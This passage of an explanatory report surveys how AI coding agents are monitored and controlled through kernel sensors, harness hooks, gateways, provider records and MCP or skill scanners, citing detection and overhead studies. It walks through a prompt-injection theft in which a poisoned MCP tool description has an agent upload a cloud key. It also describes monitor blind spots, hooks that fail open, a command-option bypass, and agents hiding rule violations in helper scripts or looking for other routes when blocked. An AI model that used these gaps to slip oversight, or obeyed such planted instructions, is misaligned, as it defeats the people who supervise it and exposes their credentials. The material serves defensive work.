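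Cui and colleagues also show that, even if every file operation involves the kernel, a sensor records only the operations for which somebody has attached a probe. Agent-Warden doesn't follow files that a program maps into its memory and then reads directly, or operations that a program submits through `io_uring`, a Linux facility for queuing many requests at once. Its marks on files also disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear earlier if the kernel runs short of memory, so a job that an agent schedules for next month could easily outlast them.

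### What recording costs in speed

Bao and colleagues timed AgentSight as well as their own sensor, so AgentSight has two sets of measurements. Both teams used Claude Code on similar tasks, but with different code, models and machines. The percentages show how much longer each task took with the sensor running.

| Task | AgentSight, its developers' tests (3 runs) | AgentSight, AgentLoupe team's tests (5 runs) | AgentLoupe (5 runs) |
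|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's developers advertise an overhead of less than 3%. That is the average across three tasks in their own tests, and two of the three had a higher overhead. The differences are small in seconds. Writing code, for example, took 23.64 seconds with AgentSight and 22.54 without it.

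With so few runs, differences of this size could easily be random. A model may take an extra turn on one run or reply more slowly on another, and neither team reports how much its results varied. For example, in one AgentLoupe measurement with label-passing switched off, compilation appeared to be 0.1% faster with the sensor than on a machine with no monitoring, presumably by chance.

Agent-Warden's tests give a rough idea of the uncertainty in AgentSight's 3.4% average overhead. Cui and colleagues ran a scripted series of program starts and file operations, with no live model, for 90 rounds. On an AMD desktop processor, one version of the sensor had an average overhead of 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If AgentSight's results varied by the same amount, its three runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 percentage points either side of the average, or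 0.4% to 6.4%. Live agents probably vary more than a script, which would make the interval wider.

The timings are good enough to show that neither sensor doubled the time these tasks took, but not to rank the two on repository work or code writing. The compilation result is somewhat firmer because that task involves few exchanges with the model. Compilation with AgentLoupe took 24.78 seconds with label-passing on and 22.97 with it off, so following labels through thousands of file operations probably accounts for most of the time it added. None of these figures includes running the second model that reads the records.

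### Sensors that can block an action

If a sensor only records, someone still has to read the record and respond, which took OpenAI about a week after the Hugging Face attack. Some newer systems use the same position in the kernel to block actions.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent can attack any security mechanism and will eventually turn malicious after enough contact with untrusted material online. The system therefore doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The owner sets out which files, processes and connections the agent may use, and how. One setting lets the agent refer to a password without reading it. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then tests whether the proposed permissions break any of the owner's general policies.

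ClawLess can also change what an agent may do in response to what it has already done. An agent that can read a secret file and use the network can leak the file, so a fixed policy has to forbid one or the other from the start. ClawLess instead allows both until the agent reads the file. In simplified notation, the rule is:

`Read(secret file) ⇒ □ ¬Write(outgoing connection)`

The arrow means "implies", the box means "at all future times" and ¬ means "not". Once the agent has read the secret, it must never send data out again.

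A compiler turns such rules into checks on system calls. This takes care, because different calls can have the same effect. For example, `sendfile` can copy a file straight into a network connection, so it needs permission both to read and to send. The agent runs on gVisor, which handles most of the agent's system calls in place of the host's kernel, and eBPF programs check the calls against the rules.

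Lu and colleagues report no tests of how fast ClawLess runs or how many attacks it stops, so the case for it rests on its design. The solver checks the policy rather than the code that enforces it. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, though they admit that no software or hardware is flawless. They also attach their checks to a tracepoint at the start of each system call but do not explain how a failed check would block the call.

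ActPlane, which shares some of its developers with AgentSight, uses a different mechanism to block an action. It attaches eBPF programs to Linux Security Modules hooks, the points where the kernel checks whether an operation may proceed, so it can block the operation before it happens. It uses tracepoints only to observe, or to kill a process after the operation. Each rule also includes a reason to give the agent. One rule, based on a real project's instructions, kills an attempt to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit, and the agent receives a message to run them first.

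Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 short coding sessions based on 38 rules. In 114 of the sessions the agent broke a rule, sometimes openly and sometimes through a script or a helper file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of these violations. Three other methods, which examined prompts or tool calls, detected 34% to 40% and caught almost none of the violations hidden in helper files. This result is the best evidence so far for the main argument in favour of kernel sensors, because the difference came mostly from actions that never appeared as tool calls. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions where the agent followed the rules, nearly always because a rule was too broad. The other three methods did so in 24 to 28. A language model scored the results, and people reviewed a sample of its judgements.

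The agent went on to comply after 31.4% of the detections when ActPlane returned only a generic refusal, and after 97.7% when ActPlane gave the reason and suggested what to do instead. An agent that doesn't know why a command failed may look for another way to do the same thing.

In a second test, the agent faced 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead to unsafe actions, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, it did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Most of the unsafe actions it missed left no trace in the events it monitored, because the harm was in a chat message or a file's content, or took place inside a separate service, such as a database.

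A person can set simpler limits with ContractWarden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, built to control access to a chosen list of files and folders. A model may suggest a setting for each item, but a human has to confirm it. The choices are `allow`, `deny` and `no_egress`, which lets the agent read the file but then cuts it off from the network. To enforce the last setting, ContractWarden keeps a value E for every process and file it tracks, where 1 means that nothing may leave the machine. When process p reads file f, the sensor makes this update:

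`E(p) ← E(p) OR E(f)`

When a process reads a file, the process's value becomes 1 if either value was 1. When it writes to a file, the file's value is updated by the same rule, so a program that reads a copy of the secret is also subject to the ban. ContractWarden checks the value each time a process sends data, because an agent could otherwise open a connection first and read the secret afterwards. Once a process's value is 1, it stays 1 until the process ends. This prevents the agent from lifting the ban itself, but it can also block harmless traffic later in the task.

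ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests, which Cui and colleagues wrote around the properties they had designed it to have. The results show that it works as intended for the files on the list and the operations it covers. The tests didn't measure how well people choose which files to list, and ContractWarden doesn't protect a secret that nobody has listed.

### The cost of blocking, and what it leaves undecided

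A blocking sensor's overhead can look low or high depending on the test. ActPlane reports an overhead of 1.9% for replaying an agent's session and at most 8.4% for building the Linux kernel. ContractWarden then tested both systems almost entirely on file operations, with 30 measured runs of each.

| System | Overhead in a virtual machine | Overhead on a physical machine |
|---|---|---|
| ContractWarden | 12–13% | 36–62% |
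| ActPlane | 33–61% | 137–179% |

The two sets of results are compatible. With 100 rules loaded, ActPlane increased the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, a large change for a program that only opens files. But a model takes 2 to 10 seconds to reply, and a coding agent spends much of its time waiting for those replies. The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it finished the unmonitored work much faster, so a similar delay per operation made up a larger share of the total.

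The sensor may also slow other programs on the machine. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues loaded ContractWarden but didn't register the program they were timing, so no policy applied to it. The program still ran 8% to 14% slower because the kernel ran the sensor's code on its file operations. A company that puts such a sensor on a busy database server to monitor one agent should measure the database's performance as well as the agent's.

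Speed aside, the kernel isn't a good place to judge whether an action makes sense. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, says that a kernel sensor can enforce fixed bans on particular files, network addresses and system calls, but can't tell whether an action fits the user's request. Reading a production password may be a necessary part of a software release or the first step of a theft, and the system call is the same in both cases. The specification therefore doesn't let vendors claim compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

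Sysdig AI Defense, a commercial product, records processes at the kernel and collects information about tool calls, MCP servers and skills from inside the harness, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. It compares each action with the company's policy and with what the agent's credentials can reach, so it can treat a password for a test system differently from one for a production system. It can allow the action, hold it for a person's approval or block it. If a forbidden action gets through, the product kills the process.

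Sysdig says the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent logs, but its announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. The ratio doesn't show that agents conceal most of what they do, because a single accurately logged command to build a program can start seven processes. A more useful signal is a conflict between the two records, such as a log entry for a test run alongside a kernel record of an upload. Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, makes this point and treats the agent's own account as context rather than evidence. The product can find such conflicts only if it matches log entries to system events correctly, and the announcement gives no error rate for that matching.

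Customers start with policies that only raise alerts and switch to blocking when they are ready. That order makes sense given how often ActPlane interfered with harmless work. A false alert wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, while a false block can stop a software release. A serious fault in a kernel sensor can also crash the whole machine.

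## The case for records from the agent's own software and from gateways

AgentSight needs root access to copy an agent's prompts as the harness encrypts them. But the harness already holds the same text in readable form, along with every tool call and its result. Supporters of a third approach argue that a company can use the harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, to record most of what matters without running anything in the kernel.

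Records from the agent's own software or from a gateway directly contain information that would have to be inferred from a kernel sensor's data, such as which request led to a command. The recorder can usually run with the rights of the person using the agent. If it fails, it may lose a log entry or hold up a session, but the rest of the machine keeps running.

### What one record contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, is drafting one for generative AI. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of a single operation, such as a model request or a tool call. The table shows the main fields, with values taken mostly from a weather query in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*.

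| Information | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Weather in Paris? |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `get_weather` |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | location: Paris |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | rainy, 57°F |
| Agent's identity | `gen_ai.agent.id` | `asst_5j66UpCpwteGg4YSxUnt7lPY` |

Each span also has a start and end time, and a conversation number links the spans from one session. None of the generative AI fields identifies the person using the agent, so a company has to add this information itself.

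The prompt may be missing too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists prompts and replies as opt-in and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. A team that keeps the defaults may therefore get the model's name, the timing and the number of tokens, which is enough to track spending but not to investigate an attack.

The format is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked it as "Development" in August and had not yet made an official release. Some field names have already changed. For example, the project renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would find nothing in newer records.

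*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. The products did not always log the agents' reasoning, actions and observations. Ordinary monitoring also failed to flag malicious activity, because the commands came from trusted internal services.

### A company's record of its own coding agents

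Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers the Cursor agent and then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains how the company used hooks to create one. Cursor runs a 280-line script at points such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Each run adds one line to a log, with the time, developer, computer, model, tool and command or file path. Because a hook runs only when the agent acts, the log also separates the agent's commands from the developer's, whereas doing this with a kernel sensor requires tracing process ancestry.

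In two months Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. There were fewer tool calls than the title suggests, because a shell command can produce one event before it runs and another after. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. The developers' agents had used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each. Before this, Elastic knew only about the servers people remembered to mention. A configuration scan could have listed the servers in the developers' files, but it could not have shown which ones the agents called.

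Security staff can also search the log for agents that opened password or key files. Agents often read such files for legitimate reasons, so Elastic looks for departures from a machine's usual pattern. This method will still produce some false alarms.

Elastic says the script leaves out prompts, replies and file contents, which made developers more willing to accept it. But each log line also keeps the original data from Cursor, including any fields Cursor adds later, so someone has to check that an update doesn't start putting private text in the log.

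The hook runs with the developer's own rights, but the program that gathers logs from every user's folder needs wider access because the script makes each log readable only by its owner. Elastic already had such a program on its laptops. A company without one would have to install it or have the hook send its records over the network.

### How a hook refuses an action

Elastic's script approves everything. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) argues that a log can help explain a failure but can't repair it, and that something has to intervene while the agent is running. A hook can intervene because the harness waits for its response.

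Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the example of a model that asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder. Before running the command, Claude Code starts the hook's script and passes it the tool name and the full command. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny" with a reason. Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason. A hook can also allow the call, change the command, ask the developer, or defer the call until somebody resumes the session. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other results. If a hook returns nothing, Claude Code's normal permission checks apply.

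Companies can use existing tools instead of writing every script themselves. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental tool from Falco's developers. Falco is an open-source program that usually detects threats from kernel events. Prempti passes each tool call from Claude Code to Falco's rule engine, which returns allow, deny or ask. It needs no root rights or kernel module. By default, Prempti denies access to folders that hold keys and prompts the developer before the agent uses files outside the project.

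Another default rule blocks commands that send downloaded text to a shell. It searches each command for strings such as `| bash`, so it wouldn't match if an agent saved the download to a file and then ran it, though another rule might. Eykholt and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in one of the IBM tests. The product let its agent use `find` and banned the `-exec` option but not `-ok`, which also runs other programs. `-ok` requires confirmation first, which the testers supplied automatically.

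In both Cursor and Claude Code, the action normally goes ahead if a hook crashes. Elastic wanted this so that a bug in its script would lose a log entry rather than interrupt a developer's work. The same default is dangerous for a hook that enforces a rule. If someone mistypes the script's path in a Claude Code setting, the script never runs and every command goes through, with only an error notice in the session. A script must exit with code 2 to block a command, because code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, lets it through. Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can set `onFailure` to `block` so that a broken hook stops the action.

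Elastic had a less visible failure during its own rollout. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so the company's management software showed a successful installation on every machine, but no records arrived. Elastic had to prompt people to restart Cursor.

### Gateways between the agent and its tools

A gateway can make the same decision on a different machine. Amazon Web Services offers one for agents that use remote tools through MCP, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a rule system for it in March. Once a customer attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule allows. It also removes tools that the rules always forbid from the list it sends the agent, so the model isn't told that they exist.

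AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates the rules with an online shop's customer-service agent. The agent may apply a bulk discount only if the customer has Platinum status, the order is for at least 50 items, and none of them are limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's status comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. The gateway can reject a request for 40 items, but this rule alone wouldn't detect the error if the model wrote 60 when the customer had ordered 6.

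AWS uses Cedar, a rule language without loops, because a program can check Cedar rules mathematically before deployment. For example, the check can find a rule that never allows anything because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum. The tradeoff is that Cedar rules can't take earlier calls into account. Enforcing ContractWarden's ban on network use after an agent reads a secret file would therefore require another component to track what the agent had read.

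### Records from the model's provider

The model provider also receives much of the data that monitoring requires, because the harness sends each command's output back to the model. Some providers let customers retrieve these records through a compliance interface.

Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains how this works for Claude Code on a developer's laptop. An owner of the company's account turns on the interface and creates a key, which an outside security tool uses to request transcripts. These contain the prompts, replies, tool calls and results, along with the user's email address. Anthropic captures them as the requests reach its servers, so "nothing is installed on the device". The agent has the developer's rights on the laptop, but they don't let it change Anthropic's copy. A tampered-with harness could still send false results.

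A separate activity feed lists events such as logins and file uploads, usually within a minute, and keeps them for six years. It contains no prompts or replies, and it can't recover most events from before the customer turned the interface on.

The transcripts leave out Claude Code sessions that use an ordinary API key or reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They also leave out Claude Code's cloud sessions, where the customer may also be unable to install a kernel sensor. Hooks run in cloud sessions, except those in a developer's personal settings file. The transcripts never include the model's reasoning, and they cut long tool results to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more.

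Arcjet, a security company, combines several of these sources. According to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*, Arcjet's product collects OpenTelemetry records and Claude transcripts without changes to the customer's code. To block an action, the product has to connect to the software that runs the agent. It returns a decision to that software, which then has to stop the action.

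The compliance interface supplies records only after the fact. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a service that lets customers allow or deny requests in real time. Before the model starts work, Anthropic sends each prompt, with the conversation so far, to a server the customer controls and waits for its decision. The same check runs on tool calls. Like the transcripts, it needs nothing installed on the employee's device. Teleskope, which sells data-security software, points out in *Claude inference hooks* that the service doesn't inspect model responses or direct API traffic, and that the customer's server can't remove a sensitive passage and let the rest through.

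### What the harness doesn't report

The main objection is that all these records describe what the agent asked for, which can differ from what happened on the machine. CNCF concedes this about Prempti. If an agent writes a malicious program in C and runs it, Prempti receives two commands, `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`. It doesn't record what the program then does to files or the network, and CNCF recommends Falco's kernel sensor for that. Anthropic's transcripts have the same limit. Sysdig, a vendor, reports about seven kernel processes per logged action, which gives only a rough idea of how much such records leave out.

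The harness can miss an event even when no child process is involved. In Claude Code, a developer can add a file to a prompt by typing `@` and its name. By default, the harness inserts the contents without a tool call, so a hook meant to block reads of that file never runs. Anthropic advises customers to block such files in the permission settings instead.

The recorder also depends on the software it records. Elastic admits that a developer with administrator rights can remove its hooks or edit the script, and that on a Mac they can change the log before the company collects it. An agent running under the same account could do the same. Elastic would notice if a busy machine stopped sending events, but might not notice a few missing lines.

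Administrators can make hooks harder to disable by installing them through managed settings, which the company controls and users can't switch off from their own settings files. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code*, the instructions for a monitoring product that uses hooks, recommends this. Managed settings stop ordinary users and agents from disabling the hooks, but someone with administrator rights on the laptop may still be able to change the managed file.

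Defenders reply that a gateway removes part of the problem, because it runs outside the agent's reach and makes its own record of each request. This is true only of traffic that passes through the gateway. If the agent has a shell and a password for the same service, it may be able to connect directly. Eykholt and colleagues recommend limiting outgoing connections to approved addresses, which could force the traffic through the gateway. The gateway also needs protection, as the compromise of the LiteLLM gateway showed.

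How much a gateway can record depends on the agent's tools. If a customer-service agent can only look up orders and issue refunds through remote tools, nearly everything it does can pass through the gateway. A coding agent does most of its work on the user's laptop, where it can delete a folder or change a program without sending anything through the gateway.

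## What each method detects and what it misses

Suppose a developer's coding agent uses an MCP server that turns documents into PDFs. The configuration lists the server's package without a version number, as Kapner and colleagues found in about a quarter of setups with MCP configuration. The laptop also stores a key to the company's cloud account. A configuration scan runs at 2:00 every morning. At 10:00 an attacker publishes a new version of the package. Its tool description includes an instruction to upload the key file as a "diagnostic" before converting anything. At 14:00 the developer starts the agent, and the harness downloads and runs the new version. Five minutes later the developer asks for a PDF, and the agent runs a `curl` command that sends the key file to an address the company has never used.

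The 2:00 scan, twelve hours before the theft, could report the missing version number and any broad approval to run shell commands. It could not report the instruction, which didn't exist yet. If the scanner compares hashes, the next night's scan, twelve hours after the theft, will warn that the tool description has changed.

A cloud inventory lists what the stolen key permits, which helps the company judge how serious the loss is. It may not list the agent, because the agent runs on a laptop rather than on the provider's platform. The upload changes nothing in the inventory. If the thief uses the key, perhaps minutes or weeks later, the provider's activity log records those requests.

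The harness log records the developer's request and the full `curl` command at 14:05, so an investigator can tell that the developer never asked for an upload. A hook that checks shell commands could block this one before it runs.

A gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. A gateway that handles model requests receives the model's reply, including the `curl` command, before the harness does. One that handles only remote tools records nothing here, because this MCP server runs on the laptop. If the company forces all outgoing connections through a gateway, the gateway records the unfamiliar address and can refuse the connection.

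A kernel sensor records the new server starting at 14:00. At 14:05 it records a process that opens the credential file and connects to the new address. The sensor can block either step if somebody has written a suitable rule, but without the prompt, its record doesn't show whether the developer wanted the upload.

A small change to the attack makes several of these records useless. The attacker can leave the description alone and put the theft in the server's code, so that the server returns a normal PDF and uploads the credential itself. The harness log contains an ordinary tool call with an ordinary result, the model's reply contains no suspicious command, and the next scan finds the same hash as before. The kernel sensor and the outgoing gateway still record the connection. If a scheduled job sent the file hours later, though, the sensor would need labels like AgentLoupe's to link the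 upload to the agent.

| | Configuration scan | Cloud inventory | Harness log and hooks | Gateway | Kernel sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of detection | Missing version number: before the theft. Changed description: at the next scan | Key's permissions: before. Use of the stolen key: afterwards, in the activity log | When the agent requests the upload | When the command or connection passes through | When a process opens the file and connects |
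| Coverage | Settings and descriptions in the places it searches | Agents and keys registered with the provider | Tool calls, but not what the server's own code does | Only traffic routed through it | Every process on one machine, for the operations it monitors |
| Information about intent | Declared purpose only | Declared purpose and permissions | The request, the replies and the commands | The same for model traffic, often only an address for other traffic | Little, unless it also captures prompts |
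| Ability to block | Can stop a risky setup before use, but not the upload | Staff can narrow the key's permissions beforehand | Can refuse the agent's command, but not an upload by the server | Can refuse a command or an unapproved address | Can refuse the file access or the connection |

### How quickly a scan goes out of date

Changes between scans, like the one in this example, are common, although such thefts may not be. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one change to the description or destination that left every identifier the same. Separately, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. The protocol doesn't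 notify people who have already installed a server when its address moves.

Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among servers that changed, at least half first changed within a day of publication. The registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to what the tools do.

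*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked registry descriptions for 89 days, but reports that neither its data nor earlier research establishes how often a scanner should recheck live tools. Scanning nightly is therefore a convention, and has not been shown to be frequent enough to be safe.

### Harness and kernel records of the same sessions

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested a setup close to the worked example. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, each in its own container, and kept both the system calls and the agent's records, including its tool list and transcript. In some sessions they tampered with a real MCP server. In others they planted instructions in a file, a web page or the agent's memory, or asked the agent directly to do harm.

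Ten detection programs then rated each session using the agent's records, the kernel records or both. The table shows their average scores for five of the twelve kinds of attack. A score is the chance that a program rates a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Agent's records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
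| Server secretly copies data to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Direct reading of a credential | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Data redirected to another address | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Misleading reference in a retrieved document | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Text that steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The first row resembles the version of the theft in which the server does everything itself. The agent's records were almost useless there because the transcript didn't show the secret being read or copied. The retrieved-document attack consisted entirely of text, so it left few unusual system calls. Using both the agent's records and the system call records gave the best score for 11 of the 12 attacks.

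These scores come from detectors trained on examples of the same attacks. When King and colleagues held back a whole family of attacks from training, one typical detector scored 0.75 on kernel records alone and 0.85 on kernel and agent records together. The best score, 0.92, came from a small language model that read only kernel records. It fell to 0.76 when the team retrained and tested the model with outside addresses and most temporary file names hidden. The staged thefts used network addresses reserved for testing, so the model may have learned partly to recognize the test setup rather than theft. Four of the ten detectors received only counts, such as the number of tool calls, and a detector that read the full text might do better with the agent's records. All ten judged sessions that had already ended, so the study didn't test whether they could block an attack.

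### Tests of scanners

For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten in each of 12 categories based on which part of the server carries the attack, such as its launch settings, start-up code or tool descriptions. One of the two scanners they tested, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, flagged 4 of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read source code as well as configuration, did much better, finding 63 of 110 servers across eleven categories. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code and eight of the ten with unsafe launch settings. But it found only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions, two of the ten that attacked through a tool's output, and none of the ten with misleading server names or descriptions. It was also weak on a twelfth category, in which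 a server's ready-made prompts distort the user's request. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

Zhao and colleagues included no harmless servers, so the test can't show how often either scanner raises a false alarm. They also assembled the servers from a small stock of parts, and a scanner that recognises one part may recognise every server that contains it. Later tests include harmless examples:

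- *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tried Cisco's MCP scanner on 130 servers with known security flaws and 130 without. These flaws were accidental rather than malicious.
- King and colleagues ran the same scanner's offline rules, without its language model, on their tampered servers.
- *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested three skill scanners on skills from sources that it had kept out of its training data.
- Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two people label 180 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They looked for anything that deserved human review, which is broader than malice.

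| Test | Scanner | Share of bad items flagged | Share of other items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VIPER-MCP*, servers | Cisco | 27% | 25% |
| King and colleagues, servers | Cisco, offline rules | 16% | 16% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, skills | Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| | SkillFortify | 25% | 50% |
| Xiong and Zhang, skills | Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| | Static analysis | 22% | 5% |
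| | VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

None of these scanners flagged most of the bad items while flagging very few of the others. The rows aren't a ranking, because each test defines "bad" differently. King and colleagues' figure also somewhat understates Cisco's performance. Their "other" sessions include some in which a tampered server was present but its attack never ran, and correctly flagging such a server counted as a false alarm.

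SkillFortify's false-alarm rate depends heavily on who assembles the test. Its developer, Bhardwaj, reported no false alarms among 270 harmless skills, but SkillFortify flagged half of the harmless skills in *MaliciousSkillBench*.

Running several scanners doesn't settle which skills are unsafe, because the scanners rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found 35,600 skills that at least one of three scanners had flagged, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. A company that waits for all three to agree will investigate almost nothing, but investigating every flag creates a long queue. A clean result from all three is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. In Xiong and Zhang's weighted sample, people judged that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved review.

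*Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives one reason for the missed cases. Two of the scanners it tested use simple rules to declare many skills safe before a language model examines the rest. Those rules had declared safe more than 97% of the cases the two scanners missed. The paper's own scanner lets no early check declare a skill safe, and it had the highest recall of the five, though this was again a test by the scanner's developers.

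Scanners are far more reliable about plain facts than about judging risky code. Kraishan checked 42 of his scanner's findings by hand in each of seven categories. Of the findings about packages without a fixed version, 39 were correct, compared with only 7 of those about code that might let an attacker run commands. A missing version number is visible in the file, but whether code is dangerous depends on what reaches it when it runs. The finding that could have prevented the theft in the worked example is the kind that scanners get right most often.

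### Gaps in coverage

A tool can also miss an attack because it doesn't examine the part of the system where the attack happens. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) compared 13 defences against 49 attacks on MCP systems and grouped the attacks by the part of the system best placed to stop them. By their count, MCP-Scan covers 83% of the attacks on registries and the software supply chain but only 8% of those on the harness. A gateway from Lasso Security covers 38% of the harness attacks, the highest share of any defence, but none of the supply-chain attacks. Only three of the 13 defences cover any attack on the network connection.

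These percentages describe what each defence could address by design. Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not measure how often the defences would succeed, and MCP-Scan's 83% contrasts with its 4 detections in 120. *MCP-38* (2026) divides threats to MCP into 38 categories and credits each of five security tools, including MCP-Scan, with covering at most four. The two counts differ mainly because each study drew up its own list of attacks, so a vendor's coverage percentage means little without the list used to calculate it.

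Both studies find gaps that a second product of the same kind wouldn't fill. For example, a package that behaves well until users trust it passes a registry's check of its description. Rostamzadeh and colleagues therefore make the registry the first defence against such a package and the harness the second, because the later change in behaviour is visible there.

### Why most alarms are false

Snowflake, a data company, has published one of the few reviews of alarms about real agent use. It ran a detector over records of its own staff's agent sessions. The detector reads the order of requests, tool calls and results, and looks mainly for people misusing agents for hacking. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions.

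| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved cases proved real, the share would rise only to 8%. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and repairs to a computer's setup. The detector's confidence poorly predicted whether a finding was real. If Snowflake had automatically blocked every flagged session, it would have stopped about 27 pieces of authorised work for each confirmed case.

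A detector can produce results like these without being especially inaccurate. Let p be the share of sessions that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless sessions it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is:

`p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)`

King and colleagues' best detector on tampered servers flagged 98.1% of malicious sessions and 2.6% of harmless ones. About 39% of the sessions in their test were malicious, so 96% of its alarms were real. If only one session in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector would flag about 10 malicious sessions and 260 harmless ones out of every 10,000, and fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2.6% to about 0.1%.

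The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration, and its closeness to Snowflake's 3.4% is a coincidence. Some attacks may be rarer. Kraishan's scanner found no openly poisoned tool descriptions in the code of 14,353 servers, though it would have missed disguised ones.

The Snowflake review doesn't measure missed cases, because the detector chose the 610 sessions and Snowflake reports no review of a sample of unflagged ones. The company says the figures don't represent accuracy in production. Without the number of sessions screened and a check of some unflagged ones, nobody can work out what share of the misuse the detector found.

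Fixed rules have the same problem. When King and colleagues applied Falco's default rules to their kernel records, every session was flagged, malicious or not. The rules treat starting a shell, using hidden temporary files and accessing certain system files as suspicious on a server, but Claude Code does all three in normal use. Detectors trained on the same records did far better, so the rules were at fault, not the kernel data.

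Language models used as judges are more flexible, but their scores can be hard to turn into a policy for raising alarms. One of King and colleagues' judges detected 73.2% of the attacks on tampered servers and raised false alarms on 7.3% of the other sessions. When the team allowed false alarms on at most 5% of those sessions, the judge's detection rate fell to 0.7%, because it had given so many sessions the same confidence score. The text a judge reads can also sway its verdict.

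### Which limits are permanent

King and colleagues describe the scanner's failure as structural. Of the 82 malicious changes they made to MCP servers, 52 left the list of tools and descriptions identical to the original, so a scanner that reads only that list can't detect them, however good its rules are. About half of their sessions involved no MCP server because the attack arrived in a file, a web page or a prompt while the agent was working, too late for a configuration scan to examine it.

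But checks before use could catch much of what scanners miss today. AI-Infra-Guard reads the server's code, and *VIPER-MCP* both traces data through the code and runs it to confirm each suspected flaw. In its developers' test, VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers and flagged none of the harmless ones. *Preflight* (2026) tests the functions of a new package version that the customer's program uses and compares their behaviour with that of an earlier version. If a new version of the PDF server began to read credential files, this comparison could reveal it before the developer's agent ran that version. A malicious package could still pass the test if its harmful code ran only on a particular date or when a particular file was present.

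*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found that a strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out most of the malicious releases it reconstructed. Such a wait might have been enough in the worked example, where the developer's agent installed the package four hours after its release. The wait works only if somebody discovers the attack within that day, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

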